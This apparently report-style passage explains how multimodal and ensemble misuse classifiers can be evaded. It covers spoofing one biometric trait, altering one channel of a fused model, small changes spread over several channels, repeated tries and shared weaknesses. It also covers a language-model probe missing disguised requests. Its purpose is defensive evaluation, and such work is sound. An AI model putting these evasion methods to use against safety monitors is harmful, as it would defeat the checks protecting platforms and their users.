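The first experiments with attacks on one channel came from biometrics. An identity check may compare a person's face and fingerprint with stored copies, add up the two match scores, and admit the person if the total is high enough. Each trait is a channel, and the matcher that scores it is a base classifier. Designers used to assume that an impostor would have to fake every trait to get in. Akhtar (2012), in *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, points out that this belief came from intuition, with no theory or experiment to support it.

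### Perfect fakes

Rodrigues and colleagues (2009) tested the effect of faking a single trait on systems that combined face and fingerprint recognition, and Johnson and colleagues (2010) tested it on systems that also used the iris. According to Akhtar, faking one trait substantially raised the share of impostors that these systems accepted, even when they used three traits.

Most of these results came from simulated fakes. The researchers took an impostor's scores and replaced the score for one trait with one drawn from genuine users' scores. This represents a perfect fake, which the matcher can't distinguish from the real trait, and it doesn't require making any physical fakes.

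Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, repeated the test with actual fake faces and fingerprints. They confirmed that one fake can be enough to fool the combined system, but argued that assuming a perfect fake can be too pessimistic.

An invented example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a system adds the scores of two independent matchers and sets a threshold that rejects 2% of genuine users. Each matcher's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for impostors and 4 for genuine users.

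| Quality of the one fake | Its average score | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No fake | 0 | 0.02% |
| A third of the way to genuine | 1.33 | 0.4% |
| Two-thirds of the way | 2.67 | 4.3% |
| Perfect | 4 | 22% |

If actual fakes get only a third of the way to perfect, an operator who assumes perfect fakes will overestimate the attack's success rate by a factor of more than 50.

### Real fakes and different combiners

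Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, measured how far real fakes get. They modelled the score of a fake as

fake score = α × genuine score + (1 − α) × impostor score

where α varies from fake to fake between 0 and 1. A perfect fake has an α of 1. In their groups of similar attacks, the average α ranged from 0.08 to 0.40 for fingerprints and from 0.38 to 0.91 for faces. It depended mainly on how someone had made the fake, and hardly at all on the sensor or matcher. The assumption of perfect fakes was therefore nearly right for the best face photographs and badly wrong for most of the fingerprints.

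They then tested several combiners on two newer collections of fakes, covering 500 fingers and 50 faces. They set each combiner's threshold to reject 2% of genuine users, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 2%. The table shows the share of impostors the system accepted, so the detection rate is 100% minus each figure. The last column uses simulated scores for high-quality face fakes, with an average α of 0.91.

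| Combiner | No fake | Fake fingerprint | Fake face | Simulated high-quality face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% | 39.5% |
| Learned weighted sum | 0.0% | 25.8% | 13.2% | 42.0% |
| Product of scores | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% | 37.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% | 51.8% |
| Support vector machine | 0.0% | 42.0% | 5.5% | 56.7% |
| Minimum | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% | 58.2% |
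| Likelihood ratio hardened by Rodrigues and colleagues | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% | 55.1% |

The first five combiners detected nearly every impostor who used no fake. When impostors used a fake fingerprint, detection rates fell to between 58% and 77%. The average α was only about a third for both collections, but the fingerprint fakes varied more, and an attacker benefits from the few that score almost like the real finger.

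No combiner was best against every attack. The likelihood-ratio rule, which amounts to adding log-likelihood ratios, accepted the fewest real face fakes but more than half of the simulated high-quality ones. An operator who tested it only on the real face fakes would have thought it very secure.

The minimum rule did surprisingly badly. It uses the lowest match score, which is equivalent to using the highest suspicion score, so a good fingerprint match can't make up for a bad face match. But the threshold had to be low to admit 98% of genuine users. The system accepts someone only if both scores exceed the threshold, so at least 53.5% of impostors must have passed the face check with their own faces. Preventing one channel from outweighing another doesn't help much if the channel the attacker left alone is weak at the chosen threshold.

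The hardened rule includes perfect fakes in the impostor population when it estimates likelihood ratios. It did worse than the ordinary likelihood-ratio rule in every column, which supports the objection to designing for perfect fakes. Biggio and colleagues also trained a support vector machine on simulated fakes of more realistic quality. This cut the acceptance rate for fake fingerprints from 42.0% to 17.9%, but raised it for fake faces from 5.5% to 19.1%.

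The differences between combiners are uncertain. The figures are averages over 25 runs, and the standard deviation between runs was 14 percentage points for the sum rule with a fake fingerprint. The fingerprint owners helped make the fakes, so an impostor without the owner's help would probably do worse.

### Attacks on one of three channels

Physical fakes have to imitate a real person. Someone who alters a digital file can instead search for whatever change misleads the classifier most. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, studied this kind of attack on three tasks, each with three channels:

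- recognising actions in kitchen videos from the images, the motion between frames, and the sound
- finding cars, pedestrians and cyclists in street scenes from a camera image, a laser depth map, and a depth map calculated from two cameras
- classifying the sentiment of film reviews from the words, the voice, and the video

In these experiments, the attacker knew everything about the system, including any defence, but could make only small changes to one channel. For instance, the attacker could change each pixel in the kitchen videos by about 3% of its range, or replace one word per sentence in the reviews.

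One of the systems they attacked used the simplest form of late fusion, averaging the outputs of three separately trained models. For street scenes, it averaged them just before the final detection step. The table compares this system with their own defence and with an "oracle", a model trained on only the two unaltered channels. The oracle shows what a system could achieve if it always ignored the attacked channel. The figures for actions and two-class sentiment are accuracy. Those for cars are average precision, which summarises precision across detection rates.

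| Task | Altered channel | Averaged models | Defended system | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | None | 27.6% | 31.4% | – |
| Actions | Images | 0.0% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| Actions | Motion | 0.0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Actions | Sound | 0.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| Cars | None | 93.6% | 90.6% | – |
| Cars | Camera image | 12.6% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Cars | Laser depth | 3.2% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Cars | Two-camera depth | 3.1% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
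| Sentiment | None | 78.1% | 82.0% | – |
| Sentiment | Words | 35.5% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
| Sentiment | Voice | 52.6% | 73.2% | 78.6% |

The model's 27.6% accuracy on actions is better than it looks, because it has to get both the verb and the noun right from hundreds of options. Under attack, accuracy fell to zero whichever channel the attacker altered. Each channel gave 12–19% accuracy when used alone and unaltered, so the two channels that weren't attacked still contained plenty of evidence that was lost in the average. On sentiment, changing one word per sentence pushed accuracy well below the 50% expected from guessing.

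The averaging method helps to explain this. For actions and sentiment, Yang and colleagues averaged the models' raw outputs before converting them to probabilities. This is equivalent to the product rule, so one extreme score can dominate the result. The collapse to zero may not apply to systems that average probabilities instead.

An early-fusion model, which joined the channels' features, also fell to 0.0% on actions. In a separate test on videos of human activities, the researchers used several frames from the same clip as the channels and altered one of them. With five frames, a late-fusion model's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 67.0%, and an early-fusion model's from 70.9% to 22.5%. With two frames, the late-fusion model fell to 46.9%. The researchers attribute early fusion's larger drop to the altered input affecting how the model processes the unaltered ones. Late fusion kept much more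 of its accuracy here than on the kitchen videos, but frames from one clip are nearly identical, unlike a caption and a soundtrack.

### The odd-one-out network

The defence looks for the channel that doesn't fit with the others. It works in four steps:

1. Each channel's existing model turns its input into features, the lists of numbers from which it would normally make its prediction.
2. A small "odd-one-out" network takes all three sets of features and outputs four probabilities: one for each channel having been altered, and one for none of them.
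3. Four fusion networks combine the features. Three of them each leave out one channel, and the fourth uses all three.
4. The system averages the fusion networks' outputs, weighted by the four probabilities.

If the odd-one-out network is 90% sure that someone altered the sound, the fusion network that ignores the sound gets 90% of the weight.

Training uses both unaltered items and items attacked with full knowledge of the defended system. It leaves the channels' own models unchanged, so fewer parameters need training, only about 3% of the system's total for street scenes. Yang and colleagues also tried retraining the whole sentiment model on attacked examples. This gave slightly higher accuracy under attack than their defence, but much lower accuracy on unaltered reviews (61% compared with 82%).

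The defended system came within about eight percentage points of the oracle in every row of the table, and usually much closer. These results are upper limits on its robustness because the attacker's search ran for only ten steps on images and sound. A longer search might have found more damaging changes.

The researchers replaced the odd-one-out network with a random one to check whether it was responsible for the improvement. Accuracy on actions under attack went back to zero. On sentiment, the random version still got 74.5% right when the voice was under attack, slightly more than the real one, so much of the benefit on that task must have come from training the fusion networks on attacked examples.

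### Comparing features or outputs

Many operators can see their classifiers' scores but not their features. One comparison by Yang and colleagues is particularly useful to them because the odd-one-out network received the differences between the single-channel models' outputs instead of the models' features. The table shows how often the network correctly identified the altered channel or reported that no channel had been altered. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

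| Task | Features, unaltered items | Features, altered items | Outputs, unaltered items | Outputs, altered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 67% | 73–89% | 56% | 41–55% |
| Street scenes | 96% | 94–98% | 92% | 87–94% |
| Sentiment | 95% | 86–95% | 80% | 79–90% |

Outputs were worse than features on every task, and much worse on actions. The defended system's accuracy on actions under attack therefore fell from 17–22% with features to 13–17% with outputs.

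A misuse detector that has only scores would probably do even worse. Each single-channel model in the action task produced outputs for 126 verbs and 331 nouns, so two models could disagree in hundreds of ways, whereas a misuse classifier usually produces one number. If the text scores 0.6 and the image scores −4.0, the combiner can detect the disagreement but can't distinguish an image that someone tampered with from one that was harmless to begin with.

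The network did best on street scenes, where all three channels show the same objects, and worst on kitchen videos, where a sound may reveal little about what is in the picture. Social media posts are probably more like the kitchen videos. A threat in a caption may come with an innocent photograph, and in the earlier example about refugees, the contrast between caption and picture made the post hateful. A system that treats disagreement between channels as a sign of tampering could ignore the channel that contains the misuse.

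Even with features, the network misjudged 33% of the unaltered kitchen clips. This didn't reduce accuracy on them, because a wrong guess only moves weight away from one channel and the other two are often enough. Such errors would do more harm at a strict threshold. In the earlier example with three equally good channels, detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate was 65% with all three and 40% with two. If the system wrongly dropped one channel on a third of items, overall detection would fall to about 56%, even without an attack. The network would also be useless for raising alarms at this error rate, because a million ordinary posts would trigger more than 300,000 alarms.

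The method also needs at least three channels. With two, a network may detect that they disagree, but it has no third channel to help determine which one is reliable. The researchers did not test attacks on several channels at once, where the channel that disagrees with the others could be the only one that wasn't attacked.

### Results on memes and social media posts

Two studies tested content closer to what moderators deal with. Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, attacked classifiers trained on the Hateful Memes dataset. They counted how many correct decisions each attack overturned, whether from hateful to not hateful or the reverse.

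| What changed | What the attacker knew | Correct decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The whole classifier | Up to 98% |
| Image | The training data, but not the classifier | 44% on average |
| Image | Neither | 12–17% |
| Image | Nothing, random noise only | 5–8% |
| Text | The whole classifier | 25–30% |
| Image and text | The training data, but not the classifier | Up to 73% |

The classifiers relied mostly on the text, but changing the image harmed their performance more than changing the text did. This is expected from the flip margin if small changes can move an image score much further than a text score. An operator who protects only the channel with the largest weight may therefore leave the more vulnerable channel open to attack.

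The type of fusion made little difference to how well attacks on a single channel worked. But all the classifiers were weak, with 60–70% accuracy before any attack. Many of their correct decisions were probably close to the decision threshold and therefore easy to overturn, so a better classifier might resist more of the attacks.

The other study, *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions* (2022), left the image and original text intact and added text about the same subject. This lowered the classifier's F1 from 0.73 to 0.56 on posts about disasters and from 0.79 to 0.61 on posts classified by sentiment. Adding a random link or a few keywords had almost no effect, so the drop was not mainly due to the length of the text. People who rated 100 of the disaster posts found the extended posts about as believable as the real ones (3.4 versus 3.6 out of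 5 on average).

These posts still contained all the original evidence, so a human moderator would have missed nothing. The classifier combined features from separately trained text and image models, so it resembles the systems many operators use, but neither dataset involved detecting misuse.

### Applying these results to misuse detectors

Yang and colleagues tried a weaker attack on the kitchen videos, and its result is the most relevant to separately trained classifiers. The attacker knew the model for one channel but nothing about the other two channels or how the system combined them. Averaging the three models still gave an accuracy of 0.5% or less. Keeping the combiner's weights secret therefore gives little protection if attackers can obtain a base classifier, for example because the operator uses an unmodified public model. The results on memes suggest that keeping the base classifiers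 private helps a good deal, though attackers with similar training data can still find changes that work.

The fall to zero doesn't mean that an attacker can always defeat a misuse detector, because with hundreds of possible actions, the attacker only had to make any one wrong answer score higher than the right one. After an attack on the images, the correct verb was still among the averaged system's top five in 58% of clips, down from 86%. A misuse detector has two classes and a fixed threshold, so the attacker has to push the score across that threshold in one particular direction. Two-class sentiment classification is a closer comparison, and its accuracy fell to 36–53% in the attacks on words and voice. None of these experiments on digital files measured detection at a strict false-positive rate, which an operator would need to know.

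The studies are also old, dating from 2009 to 2022, and current classifiers are better at reading both text and images. Better classifiers separate misuse from legitimate use by a larger margin, but they don't limit how much one channel can add to a summed score.

More recently, the Gemini probe described at the start missed 8.6% of plain attack requests and 42% of disguised ones. If its scores are roughly normally distributed, the disguise lowered them by about 1.2 standard deviations. In the example with three equally good channels, lowering one score by that much would reduce detection from 65% to 38%. The real effect could be larger, because a disguised request would probably also mislead other classifiers that read the same text.

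Operators can adapt the perfect-fake test from biometrics to their own detectors with almost no effort. For each known example of misuse, they replace one channel's score with that channel's score from a random benign item, then measure how much of the misuse the combiner still detects.

Digital files allow attacks worse than this one, which biometrics researchers call the worst case. A fake finger can hardly match better than the real one, but someone altering a file may be able to make it score as more innocent than an ordinary benign item. Other attacks may fall well short of a typical benign score. In the three-channel example, an attacker who moves the score only a third of the way from the misuse average to the benign average leaves detection at 50%. An operator should therefore repeat the test with the lowest scores its own red-teamers have produced in each channel.

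## Whether independent errors stay independent under attack

Most of the attacks described so far changed a single channel. A common argument holds that a system is much safer when its classifiers make unrelated errors, because an attacker then has to defeat all of them:

1. The classifiers miss different ordinary items.
2. An input that fools one classifier therefore seldom fools another.
3. The attacker therefore has to defeat each classifier separately.
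4. The difficulty therefore multiplies.

Earlier sections showed that classifiers often share errors even on ordinary items. The argument for combining their scores can also fail when their errors on those items are completely independent.

### Repeated tries

If two classifiers each miss 10% of misuse and their misses are independent, a system that flags a post when either classifier flags it will miss 1% of misuse. That rate applies to posts as they normally arrive, but an attacker can keep altering a post until one version gets through. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − miss rate)^tries.

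| Tries | One classifier (misses 10%) | Two with independent misses (1%) | Two that share half their misses (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% | 14% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 99% |

Independent misses help most when the attacker gets few tries. If a platform suspends accounts after three flagged posts, adding the second classifier cuts the attacker's chance of success from 27% to 3% per account. An attacker who gets 100 tries will probably succeed even against both classifiers. Limits on tries don't help if the attacker has copies of the classifiers and can test posts privately.

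In practice, an attacker's attempts aren't independent of each other. An attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer attempts than independence would predict, and one who keeps rewording an idea that both classifiers recognise may never succeed.

The difficulties of evading separate classifiers multiply only if the attacker sees nothing but the overall decision. Suppose one classifier reads the caption, the other reads the picture, and each independently misses one attempt in ten. Getting past both at once then takes 100 tries on average. An attacker who can see each classifier's decision needs about 10 tries to find a caption that passes, can keep it, and needs about 10 more to find a picture, for a total of about 20. An operator can prevent this by not revealing which channel triggered a flag, but honest users then get a less useful explanation.

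### Small changes to several channels

When a system flags an item if any classifier does, an attacker has to get past every classifier. When the system adds the scores instead, the attacker only has to get the total below the threshold.

The example post has log-odds of 2.40 and a threshold of 0. If the attacker lowers each channel's log-likelihood ratio by slightly more than 0.8, the text falls to about 2.2, the image to 1.7 and the audio to 0.7, and the post's log-odds fall below the threshold. All three channels still point towards misuse, and the text alone still has a likelihood ratio of about 9.

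The next table shows the same effect on the three equally good channels from earlier. Without an attack, the system detects 65% of misuse at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Changes are measured in within-class standard deviations.

| Each altered score falls by | One channel altered | Two altered | Three altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 42% | 31% |
| 1 | 42% | 22% | 9% |
| 2 | 22% | 2.6% | 0.1% |

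Lowering three scores by 1 has the same effect as lowering one score by 3, but it may be much easier. If effort grows with the square of the change, for example, the single large change takes nine units and the three small ones take three in total. This fits the earlier results on memes, where changing both image and text could overturn more correct decisions than changing the image alone did on average.

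### Shared causes of failure

Two classifiers can have nearly independent errors on ordinary items and still share a weakness that an attacker can exploit. Suppose 0.5% of misuse posts are in a dialect that was absent from the training data of two text classifiers, and both miss all of them. On other misuse posts, each classifier misses 10%, independently of the other. The correlation between their misses is only 0.04, and a system that flags whatever either one flags misses 1.5% of misuse overall, but an attacker who discovers the dialect can evade that system every time.

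Labelling errors can also make the classifiers for different channels fail together. If the people who labelled the training posts wrongly marked advertisements for a new drug as harmless, the text, image and audio classifiers would all learn to pass them.

Several classifiers may also use the same backbone, a large pretrained network that turns inputs into features. If an attacker makes a harmful item's features match those of a harmless one, every classifier that uses only those features will score the two items the same.

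*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes one such case, a defence that paired an image classifier with a tampering detector. The classifier used features from VGG, a pretrained network, and an attack on those features succeeded every time. Even when an earlier attack targeted only the classifier, the detector caught just 10% of the altered images.

### Transfer between classifiers

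An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to mislead a classifier. It transfers if it also misleads a classifier the attacker didn't target.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how much two classifiers' weaknesses overlap. They trained two neural networks of different depths to read handwritten digits, then looked for directions, all at right angles to one another, in which changing an image would fool the first network. They found an average of about 44 per image, of which about 25 also fooled the second network. Random combinations of the shared directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, a type designed for images, only about two of 15 directions fooled both networks, but random combinations still fooled the second 63% of the time.

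They also compared a neural network with two simpler types of classifier, on digits and on Android malware. For most pairs, the two classifiers' decision boundaries were closer to each other than a typical input was to either one. A change that moves an input slightly further than needed to cross one boundary is therefore likely to cross the other as well.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives two explanations from earlier research for why one attack can fool several models. The first is that models trained on the same task learn similar functions. The second is that models that rely on the same weak features fail when those features change.

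All these classifiers read the same input, which limits what the results imply about separate channels. Altering a picture's pixels can't change the score of a classifier that reads only the caption. The results apply more directly to an operator who runs several classifiers on the same text.

### Ensembles of weak defences

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. One experiment combined three detectors of altered images, developed separately by Gong, Metzen, Feinman and their respective colleagues. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it, so the attacker had to get past all three. The paper assumes that the attacker knew everything about the system.

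Without the detectors, the attacker had to change an image by 0.11, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered pixel values. Using all three detectors raised this to 0.18, about 60% more, but the change was still imperceptible. To find out why the detectors added so little, He and colleagues altered images to fool one detector at a time, then tested those images on the others.

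| Detector that the attacker targeted | Also fooled Gong's | Also fooled Metzen's | Also fooled Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's | 21% | 18% | – |

Attacks on Gong's or Metzen's detector nearly always fooled Feinman's too, so Feinman's added little protection once an attacker had beaten either one. Attacks on Feinman's seldom fooled the other two, so an operator who tested only those attacks would have overestimated how independent the detectors' errors were. The experiment used at most 100 images, so the percentages are approximate.

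He et al. also attacked two systems whose designers had chosen parts to complement each other. The first simplified an image in two ways and compared a classifier's outputs before and after. On digits, fooling the full system took a 23% larger change to the image than fooling its strongest part, but on colour photographs it took a smaller change. The second system used many specialist classifiers and a generalist, and fooling it took an 81% larger change than fooling a single classifier. Combining defences sometimes helped, but much less than it would if the difficulties of fooling each part multiplied. The size of a change is only a rough measure of the attacker's effort, and someone evading moderation may not care if a change is visible.

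*On Adaptive Attacks* reports a similar failure in a system of many networks, each trained to split the same classes into two groups in a different way. Its designers hoped that inputs crafted to fool one network would not fool the others, and reported 57% accuracy under attack. A better attack reduced that to under 5%. The original attack had failed largely because the system's last calculation was numerically unstable, which disrupted the search for adversarial inputs.

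*ATHENA* (2020) gives a more optimistic view of combining weak defences. It tested random groups of 2 to 14 defences from a library of 22, and the error rate of the worst groups against one attack fell from 50% to 26%. It concludes that a robust ensemble needs a diverse set of weak defences. This is compatible with He and colleagues' findings, because diversity can be necessary without being enough.

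The evidence closest to misuse detection comes from *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024), which tested 12 detectors against 15 types of attack on five datasets of network intrusions, malware and spam. Some of the ensembles mixed neural networks with decision trees, which should make their errors less alike. *CARE* found that combining models did not guarantee more robustness against attackers who adapt to the defence. But it also reports that its own training method, which learns how much weight to give different attacks, did withstand adaptive attacks.

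### Training classifiers to have different weaknesses

Developers can also try to reduce transfer during training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) describes diversity training, which penalises networks for having similar gradients. A network's gradient is the direction of change to an input that increases its error fastest, so if two networks' gradients point the same way, one change is likely to increase both networks' errors.

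The experiments used groups of five networks trained to classify small photographs. The attacker knew the networks' design and training data but not their learned parameters, and had to develop the attacks using a similar group. The table gives accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks.

| Training of the five networks | No attack | Each pixel changed by up to 3% of its range | Up to 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
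| Ordinary | 85.1% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| Diversity training | 82.4% | 35.0% | 5.6% |
| Training on altered images | 82.9% | 59.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 80.5% | 66.9% | 54.2% |

Diversity training helped considerably against small changes but hardly at all against larger ones. Training on altered images worked better than diversity training, and combining the two worked best. Kariyappa and Qureshi did not test attackers with full access to the networks.

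Later tests that did give attackers full access were much less favourable. *TRS* (2021) compared several training methods, including its own and two that encourage different kinds of diversity. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) rewards networks for differing in which wrong answers they rate most likely, and *DVERGE* (2020) trains each network to resist changes that exploit the others' weak features. The table gives accuracy on small photographs under one standard attack.

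| Training method | Pixels changed by up to 1% | Up to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity training | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| Different wrong answers | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| *DVERGE* | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| *TRS*, gradient penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *TRS*, complete method | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The original reported accuracy for the method that rewards different wrong answers was 48.4% at the 1% level. *On Adaptive Attacks* points out that the original attacks searched for only ten steps, which was probably too few. The attack in the table used 50 steps, though it may not have targeted exactly the same networks.

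*TRS* also explains why different gradients aren't enough. A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an input, and two networks' decision boundaries can run close together even if their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. For an attack that aims at one particular wrong label, as a misuse detector's attackers aim at "benign", *TRS* proves that the probability of fooling both networks is at most

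(L₁ + L₂) / (m − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

provided that the denominator is positive. L₁ and L₂ are the networks' average errors on unaltered inputs, and m is the lowest error that either network assigns to the wrong label. The attacker can change an input by at most ε, and B is the largest possible size of a gradient. S is the highest similarity between the two networks' gradients, which is 1 if they ever point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles at their most similar. The last quantity, β, limits how quickly a gradient can change between nearby inputs.

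Reducing S from 1 to 0 lowers the factor in brackets only from 2 to 1.71. If β is large, the last term can still bring the denominator close to zero, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The complete *TRS* method therefore also trains the networks to have small, slowly changing gradients.

Even *TRS* kept only 15.1% accuracy when pixels changed by up to 2%. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) later found that none of the individual networks trained with these last three methods was robust. It tested systems that pick one network at random for each input. A new attack beat these systems more often than a standard attack did, and much more often for *TRS* and *DVERGE*. Systems that average their networks might do better. *LOTOS* (2024) notes that more recent diversity training methods often add training on altered images.

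### Channels that an attacker can't freely change

Adversarial inputs do not always transfer between classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a set of digits on which they did not transfer between two simple types of classifier. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) argues that transfer would be impossible if models relied on distinct, robust features. Classifiers on different channels come closer to meeting that condition than several networks that all take the same photograph as input.

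Physically different channels make attacks harder in a way that these image experiments don't measure. Someone who fakes both a face and a fingerprint has to make two objects from different materials, and usually has to appear in person for every attempt. On a social media platform, the attacker has to alter both the caption and the picture. This is easier than faking a fingerprint, but preserving the harmful message still rules out many changes.

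A channel that the sender can't edit, such as account age or complaints from recipients, helps more. In the example with three equally good channels, lowering every score by 1 standard deviation cuts detection to 9%. If the attacker can lower only two of the scores, detection falls only to 22%. But when the scores are simply added, large enough changes to those two can still cancel the third channel's evidence. Attackers may also get around a channel that seems out of reach, for instance by buying old accounts.

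A language model's activations are an intermediate case. A user of a hosted model can't see or edit them directly, but changing the prompt changes both the activations and the text that an external classifier reads. Cunningham and colleagues found a relatively low correlation between activation-based scores and external classifier scores, but they measured it on attacks aimed at other systems, so it may not hold when attackers target both together.

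### Measuring shared misses under attack

To find out whether errors stay independent, an operator has to let red-teamers attack the whole system and adapt to its responses. The operator should record every classifier's score on every attempt, including the failed ones. Successful attempts alone would be misleading, because the system missed all of them by definition.

Suppose red-teamers make 1,000 attempts that keep the harmful content intact. The text classifier misses 300 and the image classifier misses 200, each at its own threshold. If the misses were independent, the two classifiers would miss about 60 of the same attempts. If they actually miss 150 of the same attempts, the correlation between their misses is 0.49, even if the correlation was zero on ordinary misuse. When the combiner adds scores, the operator also needs to count the attempts that the combined score missed, since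 these can include attempts that one classifier alone would have flagged.

Red-teamers should also attack each classifier separately, as He and colleagues did, to show the operator how often the others miss the same items. The results can depend heavily on which classifier they target first.

If difficulty multiplies, and the text and image classifiers each take 10 tries to evade, evading both should take about 100. An operator can test this by giving red-teamers the same information and time against each classifier alone and against both together, then comparing the number of tries. The operator should group attempts that use the same method, since they aren't independent trials.

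## Combiners that limit the influence of one channel

In a sum of log-likelihood ratios, one altered score can cancel all the other evidence because nothing limits how negative it can be. A combiner can impose a limit, but this also discards some genuine evidence that a post is benign. Some limits lower the detection rate by only a few percentage points.

### Clipping

The simplest limit is a floor. If a channel's log-likelihood ratio is below the floor, the combiner uses the floor instead. If an attacker lowers the example post's text score from 3.0 to −4.0, a combiner with a floor above −4.0 uses the floor in place of the attacked score.

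| Treatment of the text | Text contributes | Combined log-odds | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | −4.0 | −4.60 | 1% |
| Floor of −1 | −1.0 | −1.60 | 17% |
| Floor of 0 | 0 | −0.60 | 35% |
| Text missing, neutral value | 0 | −0.60 | 35% |

With a floor of 0, the attacked channel counts as if it were missing. The system still misses this post because the floor can't restore the evidence that the attacker removed, and the image and audio together add only 4.0 to a prior of −4.60. The system would flag a post whose other channels were slightly more suspicious. Without a floor, the attacker could cancel that extra evidence too by lowering the text score further.

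A floor of 0 raises the scores of benign posts because it discards all evidence that a post is benign. In the model with three equally good channels, a benign post's log-likelihood ratio averages −2 in each channel without the floor. If the operator adds the floor and keeps the old threshold, the false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. To bring it back to 0.1%, the operator must raise the threshold on the summed log-likelihood ratios from 4.7 to 5.8, so the system misses more misuse.

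The next table shows detection rates after the operator resets every threshold to give a 0.1% false-positive rate. The attacker always alters the same channel, and the size of the change is measured in within-class standard deviations.

| Rule | No attack | One score lowered by 2 | One score as low as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 65% | 22% | 0% |
| Floor of −2 | 64% | 25% | 16% |
| Floor of −1 | 62% | 28% | 23% |
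| Floor of 0 | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Leave out the lowest score | 51% | 30% | 29% |
| Median | 45% | 23% | 22% |

A floor of −1 lowers detection by three percentage points when there is no attack and keeps it at 23% under the worst attack on one channel. A floor of −2 gives less protection but lowers detection without an attack by only one point. Raising the floor from −1 to 0 lowers detection without an attack by another five points and raises it under the worst attack by only four.

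The right floor depends on how often attackers alter the channel. Suppose that in a share ε of misuse posts, someone has altered the text so that it scores like ordinary benign text. The log-likelihood ratio of a text score is then

ln((1 − ε) × e^LLR + ε)

which can never fall below ln ε. If attackers alter the text of one misuse post in ten, the floor is −2.3, and if they alter one in a hundred, it is −4.6. A floor of 0 is right only if every misuse post has altered text. The hardened likelihood-ratio rule in biometrics used similar reasoning with perfect fakes, and it did worse than the ordinary rule against real ones, so an operator should test a floor against real attacks before relying on it.

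Floors have two other limits. They don't help when an attacker makes small changes to every channel. If the attacker lowers all three scores by 1, the plain sum detects 9% of misuse and the sum with a floor of −1 detects 8%. Floors also make false alarms slightly easier to cause. If someone raises one benign score by 2, the false-positive rate is 2.6% with the plain sum and 3.8% with a floor of −1.

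A ceiling on each log-likelihood ratio limits false alarms. At a base rate of 1% and a threshold of even odds, a ceiling just under 4.60 keeps any one channel from flagging a post on its own when the others are neutral. The same ceiling would stop a joint classifier from flagging posts whose parts are harmful only in combination, so that classifier needs the separate threshold described earlier.

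### Trimming and even weights

A trimmed rule drops extreme scores and adds the rest. With three channels, dropping both the highest and the lowest gives the median. In the table, dropping only the lowest score gives slightly more protection than a floor of 0, but it detects six percentage points less misuse when there is no attack. This is because it ignores the lowest score even when that score is correct and only mild evidence against misuse. Trimming is better suited to systems with many channels, because each dropped score is then a smaller part of the evidence.

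Another proposal is to spread the weights evenly so that no channel has much influence. With only a few channels, this loses more than it gains. Suppose one channel has a separation of 3 and two others have separations of 1, all independent.

| Weights | No attack | Strong channel lowered by 2 | One weak channel lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (3:1:1) | 59% | 6% | 35% |
| Even (1:1:1) | 42% | 9% | 9% |

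These are detection rates at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Even weights lower detection by 17 points without an attack and raise it by three if the attacker reaches the strong channel. If the attacker can reach only a weak channel, even weights make detection much worse. It makes more sense to reduce the weight of channels that senders can easily alter, however strong those channels are. Even weights are more useful in a classifier with thousands of inputs, such as the words in an email, when an attacker can change only a few of them.

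### Monotone classifiers

Non-negative weights don't limit how much a lowered score in one channel can reduce the total. Monotone base classifiers help when attackers can only add content, because added content can never lower their scores.

Microsoft added its first monotone malware classifiers to its antivirus service in late 2018. They were logistic regressions that used only features pointing towards malware. Attackers often add clean features to a malicious file, for instance by signing it with a certificate obtained under a false identity. Such additions don't affect these classifiers' scores, so an attacker has to remove malicious features to evade them.

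The monotone classifiers detected less malware overall than unrestricted ones, so Microsoft ran both and combined them by stacking. By its own count, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one monotone classifier blocked malware that nothing else caught. That figure shows that the classifier was useful, but measuring how much it improved detection would also require its false-positive rate and the total number of attacks.

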